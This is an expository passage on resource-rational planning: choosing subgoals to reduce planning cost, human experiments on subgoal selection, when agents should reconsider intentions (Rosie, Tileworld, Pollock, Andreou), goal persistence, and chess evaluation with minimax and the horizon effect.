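where the maximum runs over every subgoal z in Z and over g itself, and V(g, g) = 0. In words, the agent picks the next subgoal for which the value of the leg plus the value of the rest of the trip is highest. Because g is among the choices, it can also plan straight to the goal.

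At the top level, the agent chooses the set of subgoals. It will use the same set for many trips, so it averages over them:

V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) × V(s, g),

where p(s, g) is the probability that it will need to go from s to g. The best set is the one with the highest average.

A small map shows how the levels fit together. A bridge lies between two villages of three houses each. Paths join every house to the other two houses in its village and to the bridge. An agent makes each of the 7 × 6 = 42 possible trips equally often. It plans by listing all routes of one step, then two steps, and so on, leaving out routes that visit a place twice. It stops after listing all routes of the shortest length that reaches its destination. Its total effort is the number of routes it lists plus the number of steps it walks.

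Suppose it wants to cross from a house in one village to a house in the other, which takes two steps. There are three routes of one step, two to neighbouring houses and one to the bridge. Each neighbouring house leads on to two new places and the bridge to five, so there are nine routes of two steps. The agent lists 12 routes and walks two steps, for a value of −14. If it uses the bridge as a subgoal, it lists three routes to get there and six to get from there to the house. With the two steps of walking, the value is −11. For all 42 trips the values are:

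| Trip | Number of trips | Value without subgoals | Value with the bridge as a subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| House to house, other village | 18 | −14 | −11 |
| House to house, same village | 12 | −4 | −4 |
| House to bridge | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Bridge to house | 6 | −7 | −7 |
| Average over all trips | 42 | −8.71 | −7.43 |

The agent would never choose a house as a subgoal here, because crossing by way of a neighbour's house has a value of −18. The bridge is a *bottleneck*, a place that every route between two regions passes through. Making it a subgoal saves about 1.29 units per trip, so if the agent used 100 units to find out that the bridge was a good subgoal, it would need 78 trips to save that much.

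The theory weighs one unit of planning the same as one step of travel. Someone who can think through a hundred turns in the time it takes to walk one street should weigh planning less, and so would have less reason to detour through familiar places.

### Why the planner matters

The agent in the villages forgets which places it has already examined, so it examines a place again whenever it finds another route there. Breadth-first search keeps a record and examines each place only once. On the same map, using the bridge as a subgoal makes this planner slower. A direct search from a house in one village to a house in the other examines six places on average: the start, its three neighbours and two of the three houses beyond the bridge. With the bridge as a subgoal, the average rises to 7.5 places, three in the first search and 4.5 in the second, because the search from the bridge examines places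 in both villages.

On more open ground, a subgoal does help breadth-first search. The search examines all the places nearer than the goal, and their number grows roughly with the square of the distance. Searching half the distance covers about a quarter of the area, so searching to a halfway subgoal and then on to the goal covers about half. In a grid example from *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the theory, breadth-first search examined 49 squares without a subgoal and 26 with the best one. A\*, a planner that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look first, examined 28 squares without a subgoal and 13 with one.

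A *random walk*, which moves to a neighbouring place at random until it happens to reach the goal, never gains from a subgoal. Let H(s, g) be the average number of steps it takes to get from s to g. Then for any subgoal z,

H(s, z) + H(z, g) ≥ H(s, g).

Suppose four places form a ring and a random walker starts opposite its goal. It reaches the goal in 4 steps on average. If it must first visit one of the two places in between, it takes 3 steps on average to get there and another 3 to reach the goal. The total rises to 6 because the walker often reaches the goal from the other side and then has to keep going until it has visited the subgoal. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if every route to the goal passes through z. In the villages, then, making the bridge a subgoal makes no difference to a random walker crossing between them, because it has to pass over the bridge anyway.

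So whether a place makes a good subgoal depends on how the planner searches as well as on the map. In the villages, using the bridge as a subgoal helps a planner with little memory, slows one that remembers where it has looked, and makes no difference to a random walk.

### Where people put their subgoals

To use the theory, a person would need a way to find good subgoals without much computation. One candidate is *betweenness centrality*, which measures how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places. In the villages, the bridge is on the shortest path for 30 of the 42 trips and each house is on the shortest path for 12, counting trips that start or end at the place itself.

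Correa and colleagues compared several ways of choosing subgoals on all 11,117 connected maps that have eight places. Their theory's choices agreed closely with betweenness centrality when the planner used *iterative deepening*, which tries longer and longer routes and stores only the current one, much like the agent in the villages. When the planner used a random walk, they agreed closely with *degree centrality*, a simpler measure that counts a place's direct connections.

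They then tested the theory on people, using 30 maps drawn at random from 1,676 suitable ones. Of the 952 people who finished, they kept the 806 who had learned to navigate reasonably efficiently. Each participant used one map, with its places shown as icons arranged at random around a circle so that the distance between two icons on the screen did not indicate the number of steps between them. Participants saw only the connections from their current place, except at intervals, when they saw the whole map. They made 30 longer trips and 30 single-step trips. The researchers chose the single-step trips so that the most useful subgoals would not also be the places people visited most.

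For each of ten trips, participants then named a place they would visit along the way. For the same trips, they also named the place they would set as a subgoal, or clicked on the goal if they would set none. Finally, each chose one place they would like to be able to teleport to.

The researchers compared their theory with two others. Solway and colleagues (2014) proposed that people divide a task in the way that gives the shortest description of the best behaviour. Tomov and colleagues (2020) proposed that people look for clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. The table gives a statistic for how much better each theory predicted the answers than random guessing did, where higher is better.

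| Account | Place on the way | Subgoal | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |
| Shortest description | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Clusters | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
| Betweenness centrality | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Number of earlier visits | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |

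Among the theories of what people should do, planning cost with iterative deepening fitted best on every question, but betweenness centrality fitted better still. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a cheap approximation to the best subgoals. That would explain both results, but computing betweenness exactly means finding the shortest paths between all pairs of places, which participants are very unlikely to have done in their heads. They could have estimated it by remembering which places they passed through most, but the number of visits predicted their answers less well. How people recognise central places is still unknown, and they may instead prefer them for some reason unrelated to planning cost.

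An older experiment gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Solway and colleagues asked people to place a bus stop where it would be most useful for deliveries, and participants overwhelmingly chose bottlenecks. But when Correa and colleagues applied the 2020 version of their theory to the same map, with breadth-first search as the planner, no subgoal was worth using. They suggested that choosing a bus stop may involve a different process from choosing a subgoal.

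The 2023 experiment relied mainly on what people said about their subgoals minutes after making the trips. Their earlier behaviour matched their answers only slightly better than chance. When several shortest routes were available, people had taken one through the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected from random choice. Those who named subgoals more often tended to take shorter routes, but the correlation was modest, and better navigators may have been more willing to name subgoals. The instructions had also told everyone that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about how often they set any.

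### How far ahead people look

On these maps, a traveller who chose a poor subgoal could always turn back. In many other tasks, an early choice can make the goal unreachable, so the agent has to decide how many later subgoals to consider before it commits to the first.

Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs During Physical Assembly*, studied this with virtual block towers. The builder had to fill the outline of a tower exactly, using four shapes of block, and could not move a block after placing it. A careless placement could leave a gap that no block would fit. Each subgoal was a rectangular part of the tower, with a value of

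U = P − λ × C,

where P is the share of the tower it completes, C is the amount of search needed to plan it, and λ sets how much search matters relative to progress. Binder and colleagues compared three strategies in simulations on 500 towers:

- The *myopic* strategy picks the next subgoal with the highest value.
- The *lookahead* strategy picks the best pair of subgoals, builds the first and then chooses again.
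- *Full decomposition* considers every way of dividing the tower into up to three subgoals and picks the one that needs the least search in total.

The myopic strategy reached a dead end on 68% of the towers and the lookahead strategy on 17%. On towers that all three strategies could complete, planning without subgoals required examining about 1,340 states. The myopic strategy reduced this to 13.6, lookahead to 9.0 and full decomposition to 8.6. Looking one subgoal further ahead thus gave most of the benefit of planning the whole sequence.

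These figures don't include the work of choosing subgoals. The lookahead strategy evaluated about 1,141 possible subgoals on average, compared with 111 for the myopic strategy. If the agent had to solve every candidate to find out how hard it was, choosing could easily take more search than the subgoals saved. The strategy makes sense only for an agent that can judge a subgoal's difficulty without solving it.

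People seem able to judge which of two subgoals is easier without fully planning both. Binder and colleagues showed participants pairs of subgoals of equal size and asked which would be easier to complete quickly. Participants picked the easier one 73% of the time, taking 6.7 seconds on average. In an earlier experiment, other people had needed about 10 seconds to plan one such subgoal. Participants who took longer to choose were more often right, which suggests that they may have been working out parts of the solutions.

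The main experiment tested whether people also consider what comes after the next subgoal. Two groups of 100 people chose between subgoals that were about equally large and equally hard to plan but led to different amounts of later work, and then had to build the whole tower. In both groups, the two look-ahead strategies, which take later subgoals into account, predicted the choices better than the myopic strategy did, though they left much of the pattern unexplained. About half of the participants said they usually or always thought about later subgoals, and about a quarter said they rarely or never did. For that quarter, the look-ahead strategies predicted choices no better than the myopic one.

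The experiment could not establish how far ahead people look. Lookahead and full decomposition did equally well in the first group, and lookahead did slightly better in the second. Participants also chose between two subgoals that the researchers had drawn, so it is unclear whether they would have divided the towers this way on their own. Even so, the simulations give a bounded agent good reason to choose only the first subgoal or two before acting, especially when it cannot undo its mistakes.

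### Several subgoals at once

In all these models, the agent pursues one subgoal at a time. This keeps planning simple, but the agent may overlook an action that serves two subgoals at once. Someone who needs stamps and milk may plan a separate trip for each and never think of the shop that sells both.

*Compositional subgoal representations* (Correa, Callaway and colleagues, 2019) proposes that people can hold several subgoals in mind and plan for them jointly. A model of this kind explained people's behaviour better than the usual model, which plans for one subgoal at a time, and better than a model that searches a few steps ahead without subgoals. People could pursue only a limited number of subgoals together, and this limit varied from person to person. Assuming that people plan for one subgoal at a time is therefore a simplification, though a reasonable one for people with a low limit.

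An agent cannot avoid the extra work by planning for each goal separately and blending the plans. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) illustrates this with a rat that wants a large piece of cheese and two small ones. The best path to the large piece through the first small one bends to one side, and the best path through the second bends to the other. The average of the two paths leads straight to the large piece and misses both small ones. The rat has to combine the goals first and then plan for all three pieces. Planning for goals together saves less work than planning for them separately, which may be why people can manage only a few at once.

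### Whether computed subgoals help people

If people have trouble finding good subgoals, a computer might find them instead. Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, tried this in a simulated farm on an alien planet. The player has 20 rounds to bring five quantities close to their targets by using costly resources. If nothing else affected it, one of these quantities, Crowding, would multiply by 1.5 each round and grow more than fiftyfold in ten rounds.

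Many people play such games by *hill climbing*, choosing whatever brings them closest to the target in the next round. Singhi and colleagues simulated 30 players of this kind and searched for the subgoal, involving two of the five quantities, that would help them most. The subgoal they found was to bring Crowding close to 0 and a quantity called SpaceWorms close to 4 before attempting the full target. With this subgoal, the simulated players' average score rose from 0.069 to 0.696.

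People benefited much less than the simulated players. About half of the 302 participants received the subgoal, and they scored 1.33 on average, compared with 1.23 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they used far fewer resources (494 units compared with 860), and 43% of them scored above zero, compared with 32% of the others. Singhi and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Scores varied enormously because Crowding became unstoppable once it passed a certain level, and the experiment covered only one farm. The computed subgoal probably helped people a little, but the simulated players' results predicted the size of the benefit poorly.

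The method also leaves the work of choosing a subgoal to someone other than the player. The program tried 1,000 candidates in each of ten search rounds for each of the ten possible pairs of quantities, and tested every candidate on 30 simulated players. Finding one subgoal for a 20-round game therefore took three million simulated games. This could be worthwhile for a manager who sets the same subgoal for many employees, but a player could not do it alone.

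The wording of a subgoal can also matter. Abel and Ho point out that "cook at home more" and "eat out less" mean nearly the same thing, but the first is easier to plan for because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

People who set subgoals, for themselves or for others, often reward progress towards them, and a careless reward can change what it is best to do. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries to beat the previous day's time. If each improvement earns a reward and getting slower costs nothing, the runner does best by slowing down and speeding up again for ever. The remedy comes from a result by Ng and colleagues (1999). Give every state s a number Φ(s) for how good it is, and make the reward for moving from s to s′ equal to

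Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

When rewards count equally whenever they arrive, the extra rewards along any route add up to the value of Φ at the end minus its value at the start. The runner who slows down and recovers therefore earns no extra reward overall. Two routes between the same states earn the same extra reward, so it does not change which route is best.

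## Partial plans and how firmly to hold them

While the traveller in the mountains compares the pass with a gap further east, both are only candidates. Once she decides on the pass, her decision affects her other choices. She works out how to reach it, turns down a bed in a village to the east, and packs expecting to be high up by evening. A goal or action that an agent has settled on in this way is an *intention*.

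Most of her plan is still undecided, including where to cross the river and what to do beyond the pass. A *partial plan* like this settles some steps or subgoals and leaves the rest for later. She gains little from the plan if she reconsiders it at every bend in the path, but if she never does, she may walk all the way to a pass that is full of snow.

### What an adopted plan does

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) describe how an agent with limited computation could strike this balance. Deliberation takes time, and the world may change in the meantime and undermine the assumptions behind it. An agent therefore needs to limit how much it deliberates, and they argue that it can use its existing plans to do so.

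Suppose someone has decided to attend a meeting. The decision gives her the definite problem of how to get there on time. It lets her ignore options that would make her miss the meeting, and she can plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there.

Her plans can leave gaps in the day and leave open how she will do something. She may decide to buy a book before she decides how to get to the shop or how to pay. This is sensible because she cannot foresee everything that will happen before then, and it keeps more options open. Spending all her cash at lunch would conflict with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not with a plan simply to buy it. She can put off the missing steps as long as she fills them in before it is too late to carry out the plan.

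### One repair from start to finish

Bratman and colleagues illustrate their design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. The first of her several jobs is to fix a terminal with a faulty display. She has adopted this goal but has not yet decided how to do it.

One part of Rosie's program, the *means-end reasoner*, looks for ways to complete her partial plans. She believes that display tubes often burn out and assumes that this one has, so the means-end reasoner proposes replacing it. Another part, the *opportunity analyser*, responds to changes she notices in her surroundings by proposing options, even ones that serve none of her current plans.

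Each proposal then goes through a *compatibility filter*, which checks whether Rosie could carry it out along with everything she already plans to do. She compares the proposals that pass, and the one she chooses becomes an intention. Here she decides to replace the tube and sets off with a new one. From then on, the filter blocks any other way of fixing the display.

The filter saves computation only if it takes much less work than deliberation. For example, it could check only whether two actions overlap in time or place, which a program can often do in polynomial time. This simple check will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with the plan, or block one that doesn't.

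Rosie also needs a way to reopen her plans, since she made them without knowing everything that would happen. A *filter override* holds a list of conditions under which she should think again. If a blocked option meets one of them, she weighs it against what she had intended to do. Otherwise she carries on without considering it. Bratman and colleagues call her *cautious* when she reconsiders and *bold* when she carries on. They describe six things that might happen when she reaches the terminal:

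| What Rosie finds | What she does | Was it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast right down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better than replacement | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, deliberating cost more than she gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | No, she deliberated for nothing |
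| A spare tube is there, but it is worse than hers | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would keep her from important work | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No, she missed a worthwhile improvement |

In the last case, the filter excludes an option that Rosie would have preferred, and considering it would have been worth the time. She may still be following the right rule. Suppose comparing two tubes usually takes ten minutes, and in one job out of five the spare is better and saves half an hour of later repairs. If Rosie always compares, she spends ten minutes per job to save an average of six. If she never compares, she misses a net gain of twenty minutes on one job in five, but she can't tell in advance which one. Always comparing would become the better rule if a good spare saved an hour,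 or if comparing took only five minutes.

Russell and Subramanian apply this standard in their account of bounded optimality, which judges an agent's program by its overall results. Bratman and colleagues accept that no setting of the override avoids every mistake. If Rosie's override is harder to trigger, she does less pointless deliberation but misses more good options. They suggest that an agent could adjust its own setting, making the override harder to trigger when the agent often deliberates for nothing and easier when it notices that it has missed opportunities.

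The weak point of the design is the list of override conditions. Rosie needs to recognise which options deserve a second look without first working out how good they are. She can't reconsider only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, because if she knew that, she could switch without deliberating. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* argues that the existing proposals detailed enough to use either apply only to particular tasks or take too much computation. It proposes that an agent should reconsider when an option incompatible with its plan is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no computation. For Rosie, this could be the price of parts. She can see at once that turning up the contrast needs no parts, but by this rule she would overlook a spare tube whose only advantage is that it lasts longer.

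### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How bold an agent should be depends on its surroundings. Researchers built Tileworld to study this, and Pollack and Ringuette (1990) used it in *Introducing the Tileworld* to evaluate a version of the filtering strategy. Tileworld is a grid on which a simulated robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Holes appear and disappear as the robot works, so a good plan can become useless before the robot finishes it. Some researchers had proposed avoiding such problems by building a decision for every situation into the agent beforehand. Pollack and Ringuette considered it an open question whether this could work in complex domains.

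Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents with different degrees of commitment. The boldest agents carried out a whole plan before making another, and the most cautious made a new plan after every step. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent time on planning that rarely changed anything. The cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, but longer planning times favoured the bold ones.

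A simple calculation shows why both the speed of change and the cost of planning matter. Suppose an agent checks its plan every n steps, and each check takes as long as c steps. On each step there is a small probability q that some change makes the plan useless. The agent discovers this only at the next check, so it wastes n/2 steps on average. For every step it takes, it therefore loses about

c/n + q × n/2

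steps' worth of time. This is smallest when

n = √(2c/q).

If a check takes as long as two steps and the plan fails about once in 400 steps, the agent should check every 40 steps. If the plan fails four times as often, it should check every 20. If a check then takes only a quarter as long, it should check every 10.

The calculation assumes that the agent notices nothing between checks, but an agent can commit to its plan while watching for changes that are easy to notice. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plans unless the hole they were heading for disappeared or a nearer one appeared. These did better than agents that ignored such changes. The two events work as override conditions. They suit Tileworld because a missing hole is obvious and nearly always matters, but in a richer world an agent may not know what to watch for.

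### Why there may be no best plan

Rosie's six cases assume that she could find out which option was best if she had enough time. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that an agent of unlimited scope usually has no best plan to find. His main example is a rover exploring an unknown planet. It keeps learning new facts and acquiring new goals, such as finding shelter when it sees a sandstorm coming. It can't redo all its planning each time, so it makes *local plans*, small plans for particular goals.

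On the usual view, a plan is worth adopting only if no competing plan has a higher expected value. Pollock objects that an agent can nearly always improve a competing local plan by adding something unrelated to it. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first is worth 10 units and delivering it to the second is worth 8, so the first looks better. But if recharging the battery is worth 5, going to the second office and recharging is worth 13, which beats only going to the first. Adding recharging to the first plan raises its value to 15, but adding another errand to the second plan can put that one ahead again. On the usual view, then, no local plan is optimal, and the robot should never adopt one.

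One way around this problem would be to compare only *universal plans*, which specify what to do in every situation for the rest of the agent's existence. Nobody can add anything to such a plan, but no real agent could construct one. Even an agent that considers only 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for 2^300, or about 10^90, situations.

Optimal plans do exist for small, self-contained problems. In one of Pollock's examples, a table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs two dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove the matching block. The player earns 100 dollars if the arm succeeds. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy, and the arm always removes a clean block but has only a 10% chance of removing a greasy one. The player has 300 turns, and between turns may pay a dollar to see which blocks are left.

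The first press of any button has a 55% chance of success, so it is worth $55 on average. A second press is worth only $4.50, because any block still on the table must be greasy. The best plan is therefore to press every button once and never look. Everyone Pollock asked saw this quickly, but none of the planning programs he surveyed could solve the problem. He explains that people don't need to consider all the situations that other plans could lead to.

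For the rover, Pollock proposes a different aim. The agent merges all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a *master plan*, M, and tries to improve it piece by piece. It should make a change C if the change raises the expected value of the master plan:

EV(M with C) − EV(M) > 0.

A single change can involve several plans. If a robot truck plans to refuel at one station and then learns of a cheaper one, it should drop the old plan when it adopts the new one, or it will visit both. If it plans to carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver together, but the combined weight may damage its springs, it may do better to replace that plan with two, one for each metal.

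Pollock's approach resembles Simon's satisficing, but a satisficer stops looking once it finds a good enough plan. Pollock's agent acts on a good plan when it has to, but replaces it if it finds a better one before then.

The method works only if the agent can plan for one thing without reconsidering everything else. Pollock assumes that the value of several plans together is normally the sum of their separate values, that the agent can find the exceptions with a feasible amount of reasoning, and that it can often repair them with small changes. He admits that it remains to be seen whether an agent can find them efficiently. Bacchus and Yang's results on interacting subproblems give some reason for doubt, since a few interactions can make planning exponentially harder.

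The strongest objection to Pollock's argument is that it compares plans of unequal scope. Going to the second office comes out better only when the robot includes recharging in that plan but not in the other. If the robot considers the same errands for both plans, or picks the best of the plans it has thought of, it can still have a best choice. This objection seems right, but Pollock's practical advice still largely holds, because comparing two changes to the same master plan also compares them on equal terms.

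His rule is less helpful for deciding how long to keep looking for improvements. It favours repairing Rosie's tube if repair is slightly better, but she still needs something like an override to decide whether finding that out is worth her time. An agent that considers changes one at a time can also miss a pair of changes that help only when made together, and searching for such pairs takes more computation.

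### Intentions an agent may not carry out

An agent can also form an intention without considering whether it will be able and inclined to carry it out when the time comes. Andreou (2004) defends this in *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning* and calls it *myopic planning*. It differs from the myopic strategy in Binder and colleagues' block towers, which ignored later subgoals.

Her argument starts from the claim that a rational agent needs to predict its future choices only when its goals require it to. Suppose an investor is thinking of putting money into a bond fund. If the fund charges a large penalty for withdrawals within six months, she should first consider whether she is likely to need the money before then. If she can withdraw it at any time for free, she doesn't need to.

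Andreou's second premise is that people can intend to do something without believing that they will. They may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home, for example, while knowing that they are absent-minded enough to forget. She accepts that nobody can intend to do something they are sure they won't do. But an agent that hasn't thought about whether it will do something isn't sure either way.

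Finally, some intentions are worth forming whether or not the agent carries them out. Andreou's most extreme case is a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives before they are due to drink, and they can keep it even if they don't. Some philosophers conclude that a rational person couldn't form the intention, because they would foresee having no reason to drink. Andreou replies that a rational person may never make that prediction, because they can see that they will gain from the intention whatever they do later, and so they don't need the prediction.

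Her everyday examples are more persuasive. When she doesn't have to get up early the next day, she decides to watch only one television programme without asking herself whether she will stop after one. Staying up a little late would do no great harm, so the prediction isn't worth the effort. While waiting anxiously for a bus she might already have missed, she resolved to leave more time before important appointments, again without working out whether she would keep the resolution.

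Andreou concedes that the argument may fail for someone who always has the correct theory of rationality in mind. If the theory rules out drinking the toxin, that person would know they weren't going to drink it, and so couldn't intend to. A more serious limitation is that agents often form intentions so that they can build other plans on them. The person with the meeting arranges the rest of her day assuming she will attend. If she doesn't consider whether she will actually go, those arrangements may fail. Myopic planning therefore makes sense mainly when little else depends on the intention, as with the television programme.

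### Why people cling to their goals

People often hold on to a goal longer than seems sensible. They finish races despite bad injuries, and in laboratory tasks they keep pursuing a goal when switching would earn them more. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to stay with their goal once they saw the costs. A common explanation for such persistence is the *sunk-cost* effect, in which people continue because of what they have already spent, but these participants had not yet invested anything in either goal.

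Holton and colleagues argue that this stubbornness is often useful. If someone decides in the morning to make lasagne, she can look only for its ingredients in the shop. Her housemate can buy the pasta on the way home, which would be pointless if she kept changing her mind. The decision may also protect her from temptation, since a takeaway that seemed unappealing in the morning may look much better when she walks past it hungry.

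Goals can also motivate people when the underlying reasons are too abstract to guide them from moment to moment. People may play football for exercise or to spend time with friends, but once the game starts they try to win. A player can decide what to do next by trying to put the ball in the net, but not by trying to be healthy.

Some psychologists treat choosing a goal and pursuing it as sharply separate stages, with people no longer considering alternatives once they have chosen. These *Rubicon models* don't easily explain how anyone ever gives up. Holton and colleagues suggest that people monitor how well their current goal is going and compare it with a stored standard, such as an average or an expected rate of progress. Foraging animals seem to do something similar when they leave a patch that yields less than their surroundings usually do. This comparison takes little computation because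 the agent doesn't have to evaluate all the alternatives, so it could serve as the kind of override condition Rosie needs.

In one experiment, participants worked towards a chosen goal while the values of that goal and of the alternatives changed independently. As they progressed, they paid less attention to the alternatives but still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed participants were the worst at reporting details about the alternatives. This fits the idea that people save attention by ignoring other goals.

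Limits on attention seem to shape how people pursue goals. In *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020) asked people to bring a simulated farm to a target state. Participants were much less efficient than an ideal planner, and models with limited attention and foresight predicted their choices better than the ideal model did. None of this establishes that people hold their goals as firmly as they should. If commitment is an adaptation to limited resources, people should hold their goals more firmly when there are many alternatives or information is hard to get, but Holton and colleagues leave open whether they do.

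### When a subgoal outlives its purpose

An agent can monitor its progress toward a goal and still pursue that goal after it no longer needs it. Suppose an agent wants caffeine, decides on coffee, and hands the task of getting coffee to a subprocess, a part of its program that works on that task alone. The coffee machine is broken, so the agent makes tea instead. The subprocess should now stop, but if its only goal is to get coffee, it still has reason to continue. It may send the agent to a coffee shop, or interfere with other subprocesses that are using the agent's time and money. Checking progress might not reveal the problem, because the trip to the shop could be going well.

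*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) addresses this problem by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. In this account, an agent committed to a goal keeps it until the agent believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. If the agent adopted the goal for a further reason, it may also drop the goal when it believes that reason no longer holds. Only this last condition applies in the coffee example. The agent has no coffee and could still get some from the shop open down the road, but it no longer needs any.

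An agent can apply this rule by storing each subgoal with the reason for it. It doesn't need to keep rechecking every reason, because the process seeking caffeine can cancel the search for coffee as soon as it has the tea. But an agent may have several reasons for a subgoal, and should cancel it only when none of them remains. If the agent had also promised a colleague a cup of coffee, the search should continue.

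People often lose track of why they adopted an intermediate goal, and some of these goals even turn into terminal ones. Holton and colleagues suggest that the motivation that makes goals useful can contribute to this. For example, a footballer who took up the game for her health may become so absorbed in winning that she plays through an injury.

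## Positional advantage in chess and in strategy

Unlike Rosie, who had a display to mend, or the traveller, who had a pass to reach, a chess player ten moves into a game usually has no such specific goal. She wants checkmate, but she can't yet say which checkmate or which positions will lead to it. She can, however, compare two positions and judge which is better for her. If she keeps choosing the better one, she is pursuing a positional advantage. Chess programs do the same by giving each position a numerical score.

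### Scoring a position

Shannon's 1950 design for a chess program relies on an *evaluation function*, a cheap estimate of how promising a position is. In the one he gave as an illustration, each side earns points for what it has, and the score is White's total minus Black's:

| What the program counts | Points for each |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
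| Pawn | 1 |
| Weakness in a pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

The last row measures *mobility*, which is also a rough measure of the player's options.

Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop, but is a pawn down. White's material advantage is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. Black has two isolated pawns and White has none, which adds another point. White has 32 legal moves and Black has 27, which adds half a point. The total is +2.5, so White is ahead by about the value of two and a half pawns. White can use the score to tell whether a move makes the position better or worse, but it doesn't specify a position to aim for.

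Shannon called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and thought that experiments should settle such values. The king's 200 points make checkmate outweigh everything else in the sum. People dispute, however, whether an agent needs its final goal written down like this.

A perfect evaluation function would have only three values, for won, drawn and lost positions. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect who look at the pieces for a moment, after which one resigns or they agree to a draw. For them, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. Bounded players need finer distinctions because they make mistakes, and a larger advantage gives them more room for error. Someone who is a queen ahead can usually make a small mistake and still win, while someone who is a pawn ahead may throw away the win with one bad move.

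### Passing the scores back

Shannon's program looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions where it stops. It then works back to the current position by *minimax*, which assumes that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest.

Suppose the position is even, White has three moves to consider, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions:

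| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a pawn | +1.0 | +1.3 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Rook to an open file | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Pawn advances | 0.0 | +3.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If the queen takes the pawn, Black's third reply captures the queen, so the move is worth 1 − 9 = −8. White should play the rook move, which guarantees at least +0.2. The pawn advance has the best average, about +0.97, but only because one of Black's replies is a blunder.

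The program can choose a move without computing all nine scores. Examining the rook move first shows that White can get at least +0.2. When the program then finds the reply that wins the queen, it can reject the queen move without scoring the other replies. Chess programmers call this *alpha-beta pruning*, and it never changes the result.

Even so, the program can't look very far. Shannon calculated that three moves by each side lead to about 10^9 positions, which would take more than 16 minutes to evaluate at a microsecond each. He suggested that a better program should follow checks, captures and other forceful moves further and ignore most of the rest. Strong human players are more selective still. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, one master chose a move after examining 16 variations and 44 positions.

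### When the search stops too soon

If the program in the example had scored positions immediately after White's own move, it would have taken the pawn, because White is then a pawn up and the loss of the queen is still one move away. Queen exchanges cause the same problem. The score jumps to +9 when White captures Black's queen, then returns to 0 when Black recaptures.

Shannon's remedy was to apply the evaluation function only to *quiescent* positions, those with no captures or checks pending. His program would continue each line until it reached such a position, with a limit of perhaps ten moves. This deals with exchanges, but *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) identified a harder problem, the *horizon effect*, which arises from combining an evaluation function with a rule for when to stop searching. The computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on the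 Chessprogramming wiki, describes how a program inserts delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss beyond its maximum search depth.

ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* presents an example from Berliner's thesis. White has a bishop that any human player can see is doomed, because Black's pawns are going to trap it, but an early program that looked about three half-moves ahead could misjudge the position. (A half-move is a move by one player.)

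In a simplified version of the mistake, Black can trap the bishop with a quiet pawn move and capture it on the next turn. The program searches three half-moves ahead and then follows any pending captures. If White makes an ordinary move, Black traps the bishop and White moves again. The program then finds the capture and scores the line at −3.

Now suppose White instead pushes a pawn to attack a rook, and Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White moves again, and the search ends. Black has not yet trapped the bishop, so no capture is pending and the position looks quiet. The program scores the position at −1 and gives up the pawn. If it can give up another pawn the same way next turn, it will, and it will then lose the bishop anyway, ending up five points down instead of three.

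Searching deeper would expose this mistake, but a longer delay could still hide a loss from the program. The same thing can happen without an opponent. A firm that judges itself by this year's accounts may put off roof repairs and count the money saved as profit.

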